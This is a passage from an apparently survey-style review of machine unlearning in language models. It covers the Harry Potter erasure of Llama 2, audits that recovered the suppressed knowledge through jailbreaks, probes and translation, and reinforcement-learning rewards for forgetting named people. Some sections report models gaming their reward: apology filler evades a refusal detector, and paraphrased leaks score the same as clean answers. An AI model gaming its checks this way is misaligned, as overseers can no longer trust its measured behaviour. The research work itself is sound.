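Repeated names needed special treatment because the model would otherwise learn to rename people halfway through a sentence. In "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the second "Harry" would get the label "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich left repeated anchored terms out of the training and lowered the scores of their substitutes. About 150 steps of fine-tuning were then enough.

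Eldan and Russinovich deliberately kept the real names in the input throughout and changed only the target words. They could have swapped the model's internal representation of "Harry" for that of "Jon", but a user could then have made the same swap in the prompt and translated the answer back. They say their aim is to make the model forget the link between the entity "Harry Potter" and others such as "magic" or "Hogwarts", not the entity itself.

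The training looks a lot like the trigger that Ren and colleagues suspect in other methods, because the model learns to avoid certain words after text that would normally lead to them.

### Scores before and after

Eldan and Russinovich measured *familiarity* in two ways. For the first, they used GPT-4 to write 300 prompts from passages in the books, and the model continued each one. GPT-4 then looked for references in the continuation that were not in the prompt. A name or detail unique to the books earned a full point, and a typical theme such as wizardry earned a fifth of a point if nothing in the prompt hinted at it. Apparent lucky guesses earned nothing. GPT-4 graded inaccurately, so they checked the final model's continuations by hand. For the second measure, they used 30 prompts and added up the probability the model gave to every next token that they had classed as specific to the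 books.

| Test | Original | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, from continuations | 0.290 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, from probabilities | 0.244 | 0.006 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.440 | 0.414 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 0.744 | 0.724 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.807 | 0.796 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.577 | 0.557 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.338 | 0.328 |
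| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.767 | 0.760 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.663 | 0.657 |

Familiarity fell by about 98% on both measures, mostly in the first 20 steps, while the benchmarks lost between 0.6 and 2.6 points. Both parts of the method contributed. Using the reinforced model without the dictionary did not change the answers to basic prompts, such as the one about Harry's best friends. Using the dictionary alone could reach the same familiarity score, but it lowered the HellaSwag score to 0.54 and the WinoGrande score to 0.61.

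Individual answers changed just as much. When asked who Harry Potter is, the altered model replied that he is a British actor, writer and director. After "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 22% to zero and that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. After a sentence about a scar in a Defence Against the Dark Arts class, the probability that the scar was on his forehead fell from 100% to 19%. People who have never heard of Harry Potter also get scars on their foreheads, so it is hard to say whether 19% is too high without the figure from a reference model retrained without the books.

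Eldan and Russinovich say they aimed to imitate a model that had not been trained on the books, but they report no comparison with one. They also ran their method on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model trained only on synthetic text, after adding the books to its training data. The original Phi-1.5, without the books, could have served as a fairly good standard for comparison, but they report only that the results were qualitatively very similar to those for Llama 2.

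Eldan and Russinovich found some leaks themselves. The altered model included Hogwarts in a list of famous fictional schools, but credited it to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough. It also correctly gave "Mudblood" as the wizarding insult for people with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich consider this the sort of knowledge one can get from Wikipedia without reading the novels. They suspect that it survived because their training text covered the books but not the theme park or the merchandise.

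### Questions from outside

The first outside audit, *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), appeared the same month. To find text that the fine-tuning had barely affected, the researchers scored about 1,000 passages from the first four books by their least likely tokens. They kept the 188 passages that had nearly the same score under the original and altered models. They then supplied the first 200 words of each passage, drew 20 continuations, and had GPT-4 compare them with the real story.

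GPT-4 rated the similarity at 4 or more out of 5 for 10 of the 188 passages. This is weak evidence that pieces of the plot survived, because the researchers had picked the passages where failure was most likely, the openings gave away part of the story, and there are no continuations from the original model to compare with. If anything, the method seems to have worked rather well on story text.

In the same audit, researchers asked the model 103 questions, selected in the same way from 1,000. Some answers were clearly right, such as that Hedwig is a white owl and that Hagrid's giant spider friend is Aragog. On average, though, the model's answers contained only 23% of the words in the reference answers, and 10% for the questions the researchers had not selected. Those percentages could reflect forgetting or how little a 7-billion-parameter model knew about Harry Potter in the first place.

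Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, ran a much smaller test on a home computer. Shostack had not read the whole paper beforehand, so tried obvious words that a careful reader might have assumed were gone. Two of ten replies mentioned Harry Potter outright, and two more came close. One prompt asked about "he who shall not be named", which resembles the books' name for the villain Voldemort, "He Who Must Not Be Named". One of the near misses attributed the phrase to a video-game character called "Voldemar Grunther".

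Prompts without any special vocabulary were worse at eliciting Harry Potter content. When asked for a story about a boy who lived under the stairs, the model wrote about Timmy, who finds a hidden tunnel and makes it his playground. When asked about a boy who survived an evil wizard's attack, it described Jack, who was on a camping trip. In Eldan and Russinovich's tests, the model had correctly supplied the word "mudblood" from a description, but when given the word in these samples, it invented definitions.

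The clearest leak came after the first ten questions. Shostack described a news article about a British man named Harry Potter who found the name a nuisance, and asked what the problem was. The model explained that the man shared a name with "The Boy Who Lived", the hero of J.K. Rowling's series. The prompt contained the name "Harry Potter" but not Rowling or the nickname, so the model had made the kind of links that the fine-tuning was supposed to break.

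### Eight evaluations against the original model

Odd replies like these show that some knowledge is left, but not how much. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, gave the same tests to the altered model and the original Llama 2. They first repeated the familiarity test with GPT-4 as the grader. The altered model scored 0.09, 77% below the original, whereas Eldan and Russinovich had found a 98% drop. The two groups used different prompts and checked the results differently, which may explain the gap.

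| Evaluation | Altered model compared with the original |
|---|---|
| 1. Story prompts in Spanish and Russian | Less familiar, though both models scored much lower than in English |
| 2. Two jailbreak prompts | Modest recovery, with a smaller gap to the original |
| 3. Opening lines or a plot summary in the prompt | Some recovery, with a smaller gap to the original |
| 4. Fine-tuning on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the books | After 8,000, close to the level of the untuned original |
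| 5. Trivia questions | Slightly better on short answers, nearly as good with two options |
| 6. Probes on internal activations | Equal on easy questions, somewhat worse on hard ones |
| 7. A prompt to feign ignorance | Still less familiar than the original with that prompt |
| 8. Five related subjects | Less familiar with four of them |

The trivia result is the strongest evidence against the claim of erasure. The altered model answered 1,239 questions about the books, written by GPT-4, about as well as the original did, and its short answers were slightly better. That small lead is probably noise, since fine-tuning a model to forget the books should not improve its score. Still, it is hard to see how the model could have scored as well as the original if it had lost its knowledge of the books.

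Lynch and colleagues suggest an explanation. The familiarity test gives higher scores to story continuations that use Harry Potter vocabulary, which Eldan and Russinovich had trained the model to avoid. But to answer a question with two options, the model only has to reply "A" or "B", without using any words from the books. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) also reports that the altered model could still answer multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter.

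Lynch and colleagues trained a separate probe at each layer to find the right answer to the two-option questions. On easy questions, the probes were equally accurate on the original and altered models, and more accurate than the original model's own replies. Each prompt contained both a right and a wrong option, so the probe had to tell them apart, which avoids one problem with the white-bear experiment. But the wrong options in the easy set were less plausible, so some of the accuracy may come from a general sense of what is plausible. On the hard set, the probes did somewhat worse on the altered model, which suggests that the fine-tuning changed something inside it.

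The recovery tests are harder to interpret. One of the summaries names Hermione, Ron, Hogwarts and Voldemort, so a model could repeat those names in its continuation without having retained any knowledge of the books, although Lynch and colleagues tried to keep the test answers out of the summaries. The 8,000 sentences are about a tenth of the series, and any model would learn many names from them. Lynch and colleagues had no model that had never been trained on the books, so they could not distinguish retained knowledge from newly learned knowledge.

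The fine-tuning also unintentionally reduced the model's knowledge of English mythology and of how the Harry Potter films were made. In their blog post, Eldan and Russinovich had warned that the method might remove closely related material, and suggested retraining the model on whatever it should have kept.

### The same model in Russian

The fine-tuning text was in English, and in English the altered model described Harry Potter as an actor. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, asked the same model in Russian who Harry Potter was. It replied that he is a fictional character from the novels of the English writer Joan Rowling. It also correctly described Severus Snape as a teacher at a school of magic.

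Lynch and colleagues found that the altered model was still less familiar with the books than the original in both Spanish and Russian, and took this as a sign that the forgetting carried over between languages. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to write that Lynch and colleagues observed the same thing they did. The two results are compatible, because Lynch and colleagues asked the model to continue a story, while Schwarzschild and colleagues asked it direct questions. The model also answered English trivia questions well, and Schwarzschild and colleagues give only three Russian examples and no success rate, so the language may matter less than the form of the question.

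They also compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers. The fine-tuning had made the right answers less likely, but they were still clearly more likely than the wrong ones. Lowering a name's score would produce the same pattern.

In a further test, software searched for a string of tokens, shorter than a given Harry Potter text, that would make the model output that text. It found one for 57% of the texts on the original model and 50% on the altered one. Schwarzschild and colleagues require the string to be shorter because a strong enough search can make a model output text that was not in its training data. On other models, they never found such a string for random tokens or for news published after training, so the 50% is fairly good evidence that the altered model still had some of the texts memorised. Some of the material is famous quotations, though, which a model could have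 learned without the novels.

### The right word and the wrong author

In almost every test, this model gives some answers that contain something correct about Harry Potter but attribute it to someone else.

| Subject of the question | Correct part of the reply | Where the model said it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Famous fictional schools | "Hogwarts" | "Harry Hex" series, Sarah Pinborough |
| The spell "Alohomora" | It unlocks doors | "Magic for Good" series, John G. Hartness |
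| The guard of the vaults at Gringotts Bank | A dragon | "Harry Roper" series, T.L. Knighton |
| The word "muggle" | A person without magic | Harry Potter series, Terry Pratchett |
| A sport played on broomsticks | "Quaffle" | "Discworld" series, Terry Pratchett |

The last example comes from *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* by Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), who argue that researchers should control what a model outputs instead of trying to match a retrained one. They used prompts that never name the series or its hero. One described a magical sport with broomsticks, three hoops at each end and a small golden winged ball, and asked for its name. The answer should have been Quidditch, not Quaffle, which is one of the balls.

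Alkhatib and colleagues say that the model recovered the rules of the game, but it mostly repeated them from the prompt, which mentioned the broomsticks, the hoops and the golden ball. Their other prompt asked for the missing maker of a magic map. The answer is Peter Pettigrew, but the model offered a hint about a student at Beauxbatons Academy, a school in the books that has nothing to do with the answer. Both answers are wrong, and Alkhatib and colleagues don't include the original Llama 2's replies for comparison. A small model might well confuse a ball with a sport without any unlearning.

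Even so, the model produced "Quaffle", a word Rowling made up, when it was not in the prompt. A model could guess that a dragon guards a vault, but it could hardly guess "Quaffle". So the model still contains the word and some connection between it and broomsticks. Its definitions of "muggle" and "Alohomora" likewise show that it still links those terms to their meanings.

The link from the term to the series and its author changed but is not gone, since Rowling's name reappeared in the Russian replies and in the one about the news article. The substitutes also resemble the real names suspiciously closely. When Shostack asked about "muggle" without mentioning anyone called Harry, the model referred to a "Harry Harris" series by Jasper Fforde, who is a real fantasy novelist. "Harry Hex" and "Voldemar" are also near misses. The model seems to start producing the right name and then switch to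 another after a word or a few letters. Training on generic substitutes could easily produce this, although nobody has traced it inside the model.

If a model attributed Edda Morvane's valley of creeping houses to *The Iron Garden* by another novelist, a search for "Morvane" would find nothing, and a naming test would count the reply as a success. But the reply would still contain the plot, and the reader would now believe that someone else had written it. For an author who wants credit, that is arguably worse than no unlearning at all.

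Eldan and Russinovich's claim covered all content related to Harry Potter, so a single correct answer of "Quaffle" is enough to refute it in that broad form. The evidence does not prove that the model remembers the novels themselves rather than websites about them.

### What the method did change

The altered model is much worse at continuing Harry Potter stories. Lynch and colleagues found it less familiar with the books than the original model in every version of their familiarity test, including the jailbreaks and translations. An ordinary user who types "When Harry went back to class" gets a continuation with Sarah and Emily instead of Ron and Hermione. This is a useful result for an hour of computing if the goal is to keep a chatbot from spontaneously writing stories with Rowling's characters. But the fine-tuning suppresses knowledge rather than removing it, and it works best on the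 form of text used in training.

Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged that their evaluation could miss knowledge that adversarial methods would find, for example by examining token probabilities. Schwarzschild and colleagues later found such knowledge there. Eldan and Russinovich also thought that the books' many distinctive names had probably helped, and that non-fiction would be harder because it has fewer such terms and more abstract ideas. GPT-4's knowledge of Harry Potter had helped them compile the dictionary, although early experiments suggested that the extraction could work without it.

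A list of names also shows little about how the facts are connected. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) maps the seven books as a network of 1,862 entities and 4,122 relations. For an average fact, a search using the model Qwen3.5-27B found about 20 usable paths through other facts that support it. A model that forgets that Ron is Harry's best friend but keeps the supporting facts may be able to work out the friendship again.

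The missing comparison is now easier to make, at least for small models. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) trained a billion-parameter model on web text and the seven books, and another of the same size on the web text alone. The second model may well know what a muggle is, because plenty of websites explain it. If so, a correct definition from an unlearned model would not show that it had failed to forget the novels.

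## Rewarding a model for leaving names out

Reinforcement learning can suppress names without the harmless replacements that Eldan and Russinovich had to work out for every word they wanted the model to drop. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends only on whether certain names appear, this is about the most literal form of name suppression possible.

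### Fifty forbidden terms

Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, built a method called PURGE on this idea. To make a model forget Stephen King, they first ask it a set of questions about him from RWKU, the benchmark on famous people. GPT-4 reads the model's answers and lists up to 100 names, titles and concepts specific to King, leaving out general words such as "author". The researchers check the list by hand and keep the 50 most descriptive entries. A fact missing from the model's answers is unlikely to be on the list.

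An answer then earns a reward of 1 if it contains nothing on the list, and 0 if it contains at least one entry.

PURGE trains the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question the model samples a group of answers, and the algorithm turns each reward r into an *advantage*:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers avoid the list. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so those two answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the two answers and lowers the probability of those in the other six. The algorithm limits how much a single update can change these probabilities, and a penalty discourages large departures from the starting model.

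Apart from the listed terms, the content of an answer doesn't affect the reward. A refusal, an answer naming the wrong author and an accurate description of *Carrie* without its title would all get +1.73.

### What the theorem covers

Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci also prove a theorem about how fast the forbidden terms disappear. Let p₀ be the original probability that an answer to one of the training questions contains a forbidden term, and p_T the probability after T updates. For GRPO, they derive

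p_T ≤ (1 − ηε)^T · p₀

where η is the step size and ε is the clipping threshold, which limits each update. The bound shrinks towards zero as training goes on, but perhaps very slowly. If η is an ordinary learning rate such as 0.00001 and ε is 0.2, the bound after 1,500 updates is still 99.7% of p₀.

The proof assumes that every update shrinks the probability of every forbidden answer by at least the factor 1 − ηε. That assumption fails when all the answers in a group contain a forbidden term. They all receive a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the reward has no effect on the update.

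In practice, the leakage levels off above zero, so the researchers explain their experiments with a more general version of the theorem. This version guarantees only that leakage will not end up higher than in the original model.

Both versions concern the terms in the output, so a model with complete knowledge of King that replied "no comment" to every question would have a leakage of zero. Zaradoukas and colleagues say it remains unclear whether PURGE erases knowledge or makes it harder to retrieve.

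### Results on famous people

PURGE was tested on Phi-3-Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The scores below measure roughly how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply. They should fall on the first three tests and stay high on the last, which asks about related subjects the model should remember.

| Method | Blanks | Questions | Adversarial prompts | Related questions |
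|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.483 | 0.523 | 0.601 | 0.538 |
| Prompt to feign ignorance | 0.502 | 0.514 | 0.484 | 0.586 |
| NPO | 0.296 | 0.257 | 0.369 | 0.457 |
| PURGE | 0.428 | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.525 |

PURGE has a modest effect and does little damage to related knowledge. NPO suppresses much more but does more damage and trains on about 22 times as much text per person. On adversarial prompts, PURGE does no better than telling the model to act as if it had never heard of the person.

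The researchers also tested PURGE on TOFU's invented authors, for which a retrained model is available as a reference. The p-value for forget quality was about 10⁻¹⁹, far below the 0.05 usually needed to pass. The truth ratio rose from 0.475 to 0.484, compared with 0.627 for the retrained model, so PURGE closed about 6% of the gap. None of the other methods compared reached the 0.05 threshold either.

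The altered model calls singer Marie Osmond's first single "Paper Rosie" instead of "Paper Roses", an answer that a search for the exact title would miss. It gives Stephen King's first novel as *The Sun Also Rises*, which is by Hemingway. When asked what pen name the author of *The Stand* used, the original model correctly answers "Richard Bachman", and the altered model answers "Stephen King". The question didn't mention King, so the altered model still connects him with the book.

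### Counting the forbidden terms

A reward of 0 or 1 gives no credit for partial progress. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026) tried two finer scores. The first is exp(−n/0.5), where n is the number of forbidden terms in the answer. An answer with none scores 1, an answer with one scores 0.14, and an answer with two scores 0.02. The second score weights each term by how closely it relates to the target, using a version of PageRank, an algorithm known for ranking web pages. Naming King therefore lowers the score more than naming one of his minor works.

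The best weighted reward took 500 training steps to reach roughly the level of forgetting that the binary reward reached after 1,500. The final scores on plain questions were similar, at 0.350 and 0.365. Both new rewards still depend on exact matches, so they would help a model stop saying "Paper Roses" sooner but would not discourage "Paper Rosie".

These scores are hard to compare between papers. When *Beyond Binary Rewards* reran PURGE on the same model, the score on blanks fell from 0.657 to 0.372, a much larger drop than the one in the table above.

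### Four rewards for one question

To see how the choice of reward changes behaviour, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, kept the algorithm fixed and varied the reward. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and ten people from RWKU, including Bruce Lee, Karl Marx and Serena Williams. They compared four rewards:

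- The *word-list reward* is PURGE's binary reward, with PURGE's lists of terms. Call it F.
- The *anti-refusal reward* is 0.4F + 0.6NF, where N is the probability, according to an automatic refusal detector, that the answer is not a refusal.
- The *rubric reward* gives 0 to anything the detector classes as a refusal. GPT-5.4-nano judges the rest. An answer that leaks information about the person gets 0, and one that is still organised around the person gets 0.1. Evasive filler gets 0.2 if it is somehow useful and 0 if not. Other useless answers get 0.4, useful but unrelated ones get 0.6, and a useful answer about the broader topic gets 1.
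- The *refusal reward* is the detector's probability that the answer is a refusal.

One question in the study asks which martial art Bruce Lee created and how he influenced entertainment. The art is Jeet Kune Do, which means "way of the intercepting fist". The table shows scores for four invented answers, assuming that both names are on the list and that the detector and the judge make no mistakes.

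| Answer | Word list | Anti-refusal | Rubric | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bruce Lee created Jeet Kune Do." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "He founded the way of the intercepting fist and became a film star." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "I'm sorry, I can't answer that." | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| "Taekwondo is known for its kicks and judo for its throws. Films have made many martial arts popular." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

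If these four answers formed a group, the word-list reward would give the first an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58. Training would favour the leak, the refusal and the harmless answer equally, and the most common of them would gain the most. The anti-refusal reward gives the refusal a lower score than the other two, but the leak and the harmless answer still score the same.

In one training sample, the 7B model with the rubric reward answered the Bruce Lee question with two paragraphs about taekwondo and martial arts films. The answer earned the full reward, although it called *The Last Samurai* a karate film and listed *The Karate Kid* twice.

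### What the trained models did

After training, each model answered 60 new questions about the person it was supposed to forget. Another model, GPT-5.6-luna, judged every answer on six yes-or-no labels:

- *Lexical leakage* means that the answer names the person or uses a recognisable variant of the name.
- *Semantic leakage* means that it reveals information specific to the person.
- *Prompt helpfulness* means that it usefully answers the actual question.
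- *Broad-topic helpfulness* means that it gives useful information about the wider subject without relying on facts about the person.
- *Refusal* covers declining, claiming ignorance and avoiding the topic.
- *Language drift* means that it switches out of English or mixes languages.

The labels can overlap. An answer about taekwondo can count as both broadly helpful and a refusal, because it avoids the question about Lee. Before any training, nearly every answer leaked information about the person. The table gives medians over the ten people for models that had a short supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning.

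| Reward | Label | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Semantic leakage | 2.5% | 0.8% | 32.5% | 50.0% |
| | Broad-topic helpfulness | 5.8% | 1.7% | 60.0% | 95.8% |
| | Refusal | 98.3% | 99.2% | 73.3% | 18.3% |
| Anti-refusal | Semantic leakage | 57.5% | 30.8% | 45.0% | 36.7% |
| | Broad-topic helpfulness | 90.8% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| | Refusal | 20.0% | 37.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
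| Rubric | Semantic leakage | 0.8% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| | Broad-topic helpfulness | 98.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| | Refusal | 70.8% | 60.8% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Refusal | Semantic leakage | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| | Broad-topic helpfulness | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| | Refusal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |

With the word-list reward, the two smallest models refused or avoided almost every question. The 7B model gave broadly helpful answers and leaked information in half of them, but only 35% contained the person's name or a variant of it. It answered 56% of the questions directly. Results varied a lot from person to person, with the middle half of the 7B model's leakage rates ranging from 14% to 62%. Median language drift was zero throughout.

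The models' initial behavior probably explains part of this difference. After the warm-up, the 0.5B model already refused or avoided 40% of the questions, while the 7B model refused none. Since a refusal and a paraphrased leak get the same word-list reward, training would tend to strengthen whichever was more common. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 1.5B and 3B models started with similar refusal rates (10% and 8%) but ended up further apart.

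Some models also learned to give answers that the refusal detector misclassified. A 1.5B model trained with the anti-refusal reward responded to a question about Karl Marx with three paragraphs of apology and talk of internet security rules, which the detector didn't count as a refusal. A 7B model trained with the refusal reward answered a question about Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative", which the detector counted as a refusal.

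### Similar scores for different behaviour

All four rewards improved the 3B models' forget score on RWKU, where lower is better. The median score fell by 0.316 with the word-list reward, 0.261 with the refusal reward, 0.218 with the rubric and 0.217 with the anti-refusal reward. The last two reductions are nearly equal, but models trained with the rubric leaked information in 1.7% of their answers, compared with 45% for the anti-refusal reward. Models trained with the word-list reward improved most on the benchmark but leaked information in a third of their answers.

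The mismatch is just as large at 7B. The model trained to refuse declined 95% of the new questions, yet its forget score fell by only 0.036. The word-list reward lowered the score by 0.164, although half of the answers still leaked.

Balbastre and colleagues conclude that RWKU doesn't identify the behaviour behind a score. The tests also use different prompts, as the new questions resemble the ones in training, whereas RWKU includes fill-in-the-blank and adversarial prompts. A model that has learned to refuse ordinary questions may still fill in a blank about the same person. If so, the benchmark correctly detects knowledge that the refusals hide, but the study doesn't break down the scores in a way that would settle this.

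### Answers the model never gives

GRPO can only strengthen answers that the model already produces. If all eight answers to the Bruce Lee question name him, the word-list reward is 0 for each, and the algorithm has no better answer to strengthen. If the model avoids his name once in a thousand answers, a group of eight will include such an answer less than 1% of the time, and a group of 32 about 3% of the time.

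Balbastre and colleagues ran into this problem when they skipped the warm-up. They stopped a run early if no more than 5% of the groups had any difference in reward during the first pass through the questions. With the rubric reward, five of the ten runs passed this check at 0.5B, two at 1.5B, one at 3B and none at 7B. The other rewards produced no usable runs at 3B or 7B. The one 3B run that passed still leaked information in 98% of its answers. In pilot runs with the word-list reward, larger groups of 16 or 32 answers did not fix the problem.

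For the warm-up, they fine-tuned the models on example answers that moved to a neighbouring topic, and stopped once more than 10% of the models' sampled answers earned the full rubric reward. The warm-up alone did not suppress the knowledge, as the models still leaked information in 55% of their answers at 0.5B and 98% at 7B. But the alternative answers now appeared often enough for the algorithm to reinforce them, and training worked with all four rewards.

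The warm-up also gives the rubric an advantage, because it teaches the kind of answer the rubric rewards. Balbastre and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show the rubric to be better from a neutral starting point.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, wanted Llama-3-8B to refuse questions about a person. Because ordinary models rarely do so unprompted, they first fine-tuned it on sample refusals. In the reinforcement stage, the model earned half the reward for refusing a question about Stephen King and half for mentioning his name. For very similar questions about someone else, such as J.K. Rowling, it earned a reward for answering normally.

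| Version of RULE | Forget score (lower is better) | Retain score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Full method with GRPO | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| Without the warm-up | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| Without the similar questions | 19.9 | 23.6 |

The model barely changed without the warm-up, and it lost most of its ability to answer questions about other people when the similar questions were left out. RULE's ideal reply, such as "I don't know the answer about Stephen King", would earn no reward under PURGE because it contains his name. When a question describes King without naming him, the model has to recognise him to earn RULE's full reward, so RULE depends on the model keeping some of its knowledge of him.

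The shortage of useful samples may also affect PURGE, which has no warm-up. In tests on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 3B, larger models had higher forget scores after PURGE. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci take this as a sign that memorised information is harder to remove from larger models. The scores may also be higher because larger models produce fewer clean answers to reinforce.

### What a clean audit leaves open

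The rubric-trained models leaked information in about one answer in 60, but the audit checked only one answer per question, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. Balbastre and colleagues warn that the same model may leak when it samples its answers or gets a differently worded prompt. They did not test relearning or stronger extraction attacks, and a forced choice between possible answers might also reveal knowledge in a model that refuses to answer.

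The study does not include a model that never learned about Bruce Lee. Such a model might invent a martial art or respond that it had never heard of him, and either answer would lower its audit score. The highest-scoring response is a useful answer that omits everything specific to Lee, which is easier to produce for a model that can recognise what to leave out.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers trained the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Anyone with both sets can switch off the additional weights and get back the original model, including everything it knew about Lee. That doesn't prove that the combined model still holds the knowledge, because the additional weights could in principle cancel it out.

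The study also measured loss on passages about the target, which doesn't depend on the model's answers. This loss rises when the text is harder for the model to predict. With the word-list reward, the median loss rose by 2.6 at 0.5B, compared with 1.1 on unrelated passages. At 7B, it fell by 0.8, so the altered model was better than the original at predicting text about the people it was supposed to forget. Loss on unrelated passages fell by more (1.1), which suggests that training made plain text easier to predict in general and may have slightly weakened the model's knowledge of the targets.

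## Plot, argument and related facts after the name is gone

A search for forbidden names misses plots and facts that appear without the names. With the word-list reward, for example, half of the 7B model's answers revealed something about the person, but only about a third contained the name.

Some newer studies score the plot, style or argument of a model's output, and others test for the deleted fact with indirect questions. Unlearning lowered the plot and argument scores more than one might expect, but indirect questions often recovered facts that direct questions did not.

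### The same story in different words

One reason to look beyond exact wording is that copyright law in the European Union can also protect an author's plot, characters and narrative voice. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) introduces PSALM, a set of automatic judges for measuring this kind of similarity.

The researchers took works by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900, translated them into modern Dutch and English, and made about 500 pairs, each containing a request for a scene and the original passage that fits it. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the pairs, separately for each language, then used NPO to make it forget about 130 of the pairs. For some authors they targeted every book, and for others only particular books.

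GPT-5-nano scored how similar each output was to the original passage in writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, scene order and world-building. The plot score, for example, combines the sequence of events, overall structure, conflicts, twists and chronology. Each score is 0 (clearly different), 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1 (identical or nearly so).

After fine-tuning, the models reproduced the passages almost word for word. NPO eliminated exact matches on the forget set and lowered similarity scores for writing style and narrative voice from near 1.0 to roughly 0.25–0.35. Scores for character, plot, scene order and world-building fell to between 0.15 and 0.35. Some individual outputs were still very similar or nearly identical to the original on at least one measure, most often world-building or character.

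| Forget-set average | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: word overlap | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.11–0.13 |
| English: style and voice | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.23–0.31 |
| English: character, plot, scenes, world | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Dutch: word overlap | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Dutch: style and voice | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Dutch: character, plot, scenes, world | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.23–0.31 |

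Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that NPO suppresses wording more than style and story. The raw scores support this, but the English model's story scores were higher to begin with. Fine-tuning raised its average score for character, plot, scenes and world by 0.78, and NPO reversed roughly 90% of that increase, about the same share as for word overlap. In Dutch, NPO reversed about 90% of the increase in word overlap but only 70% to 80% of the increase in the story measures. The Dutch result is therefore much better evidence that NPO suppresses wording more than story.

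They also report that the unlearned models failed a statistical test of equivalence with the models before fine-tuning. But the published test results compare the unlearned models with the fine-tuned ones, on passages the models were supposed to keep, so they don't measure how close the models came to their original behaviour on the forgotten passages.

The prompts may account for some of the remaining similarity. Each prompt mentions characters, settings or events from the passage, so even a model that was not trained on the book would probably produce similar characters and settings. This would fit the finding that the close matches are mostly in character and world-building. The original models may not have been given these details, since the paper describes their prompts as abstract themes in one place and as the same prompts in another.

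The scores also depend on a judge that no lawyer or literary scholar has checked. Scharrenberg and Sun validated it on 50 pairs of texts they designed themselves. They compared only short passages, so they could have missed a model's retention of a whole novel's outline.

Material that remains in a model's weights may matter for copyright even if the model never outputs it. Scharrenberg and Sun cite a preliminary judgment of the Munich Regional Court in a case between the music rights society GEMA and OpenAI. The court held that memorising song lyrics in a model's weights counts as reproduction, however the weights encode them. By that reasoning, a developer who only suppresses the lyrics from the output would still have a copy.

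### Unlearning an argument

An argument can also survive a change of wording. In *Between Suppression and Collapse*, Makovska and Fletcher (2026) tried to suppress two political narratives in four multilingual models with roughly 12 billion parameters each. The first is that NATO expansion forced Russia into its war against Ukraine, and the second is that the United States is exploiting Taiwan and will abandon it.

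They asked each model direct questions and hand-picked the answers that gave the narrative the most credibility. They then used NPO and three forms of gradient ascent to train the models not to give those answers. They did not give the models counterarguments or sample refusals to imitate.

In their test, LENS, each stage is further from the training questions than the last. The table shows the share of answers that presented each narrative as credible, calculated from the reductions Makovska and Fletcher report.

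| Type of prompt | Example | NATO narrative | Taiwan narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Why did NATO expansion force Russia to invade? | 66% → 17% | 57% → 13% |
| Attributed | Some commentators claim this. What is their logic? | 69% → 23% | 55% → 18% |
| Contrastive | Compare this explanation with Russia's own decision to invade. | 44% → 13% | 29% → 12% |

The model was trained only on answers to direct questions, yet the narratives also became much less common in its answers to contrastive and attributed prompts. For the NATO narrative, the relative reduction was 70% on contrastive prompts and 66% on attributed ones. So a model that stops stating an argument directly doesn't always retain its structure.

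Some of the reduction comes from broken answers. On direct questions about NATO, 14% of the outputs after training were empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable, and these count as answers without the narrative. Makovska and Fletcher allow for this when they choose how long to train a model. If *s* is the relative reduction and *g* is the share of unusable answers, the score is

SCE = s(1 − g)²

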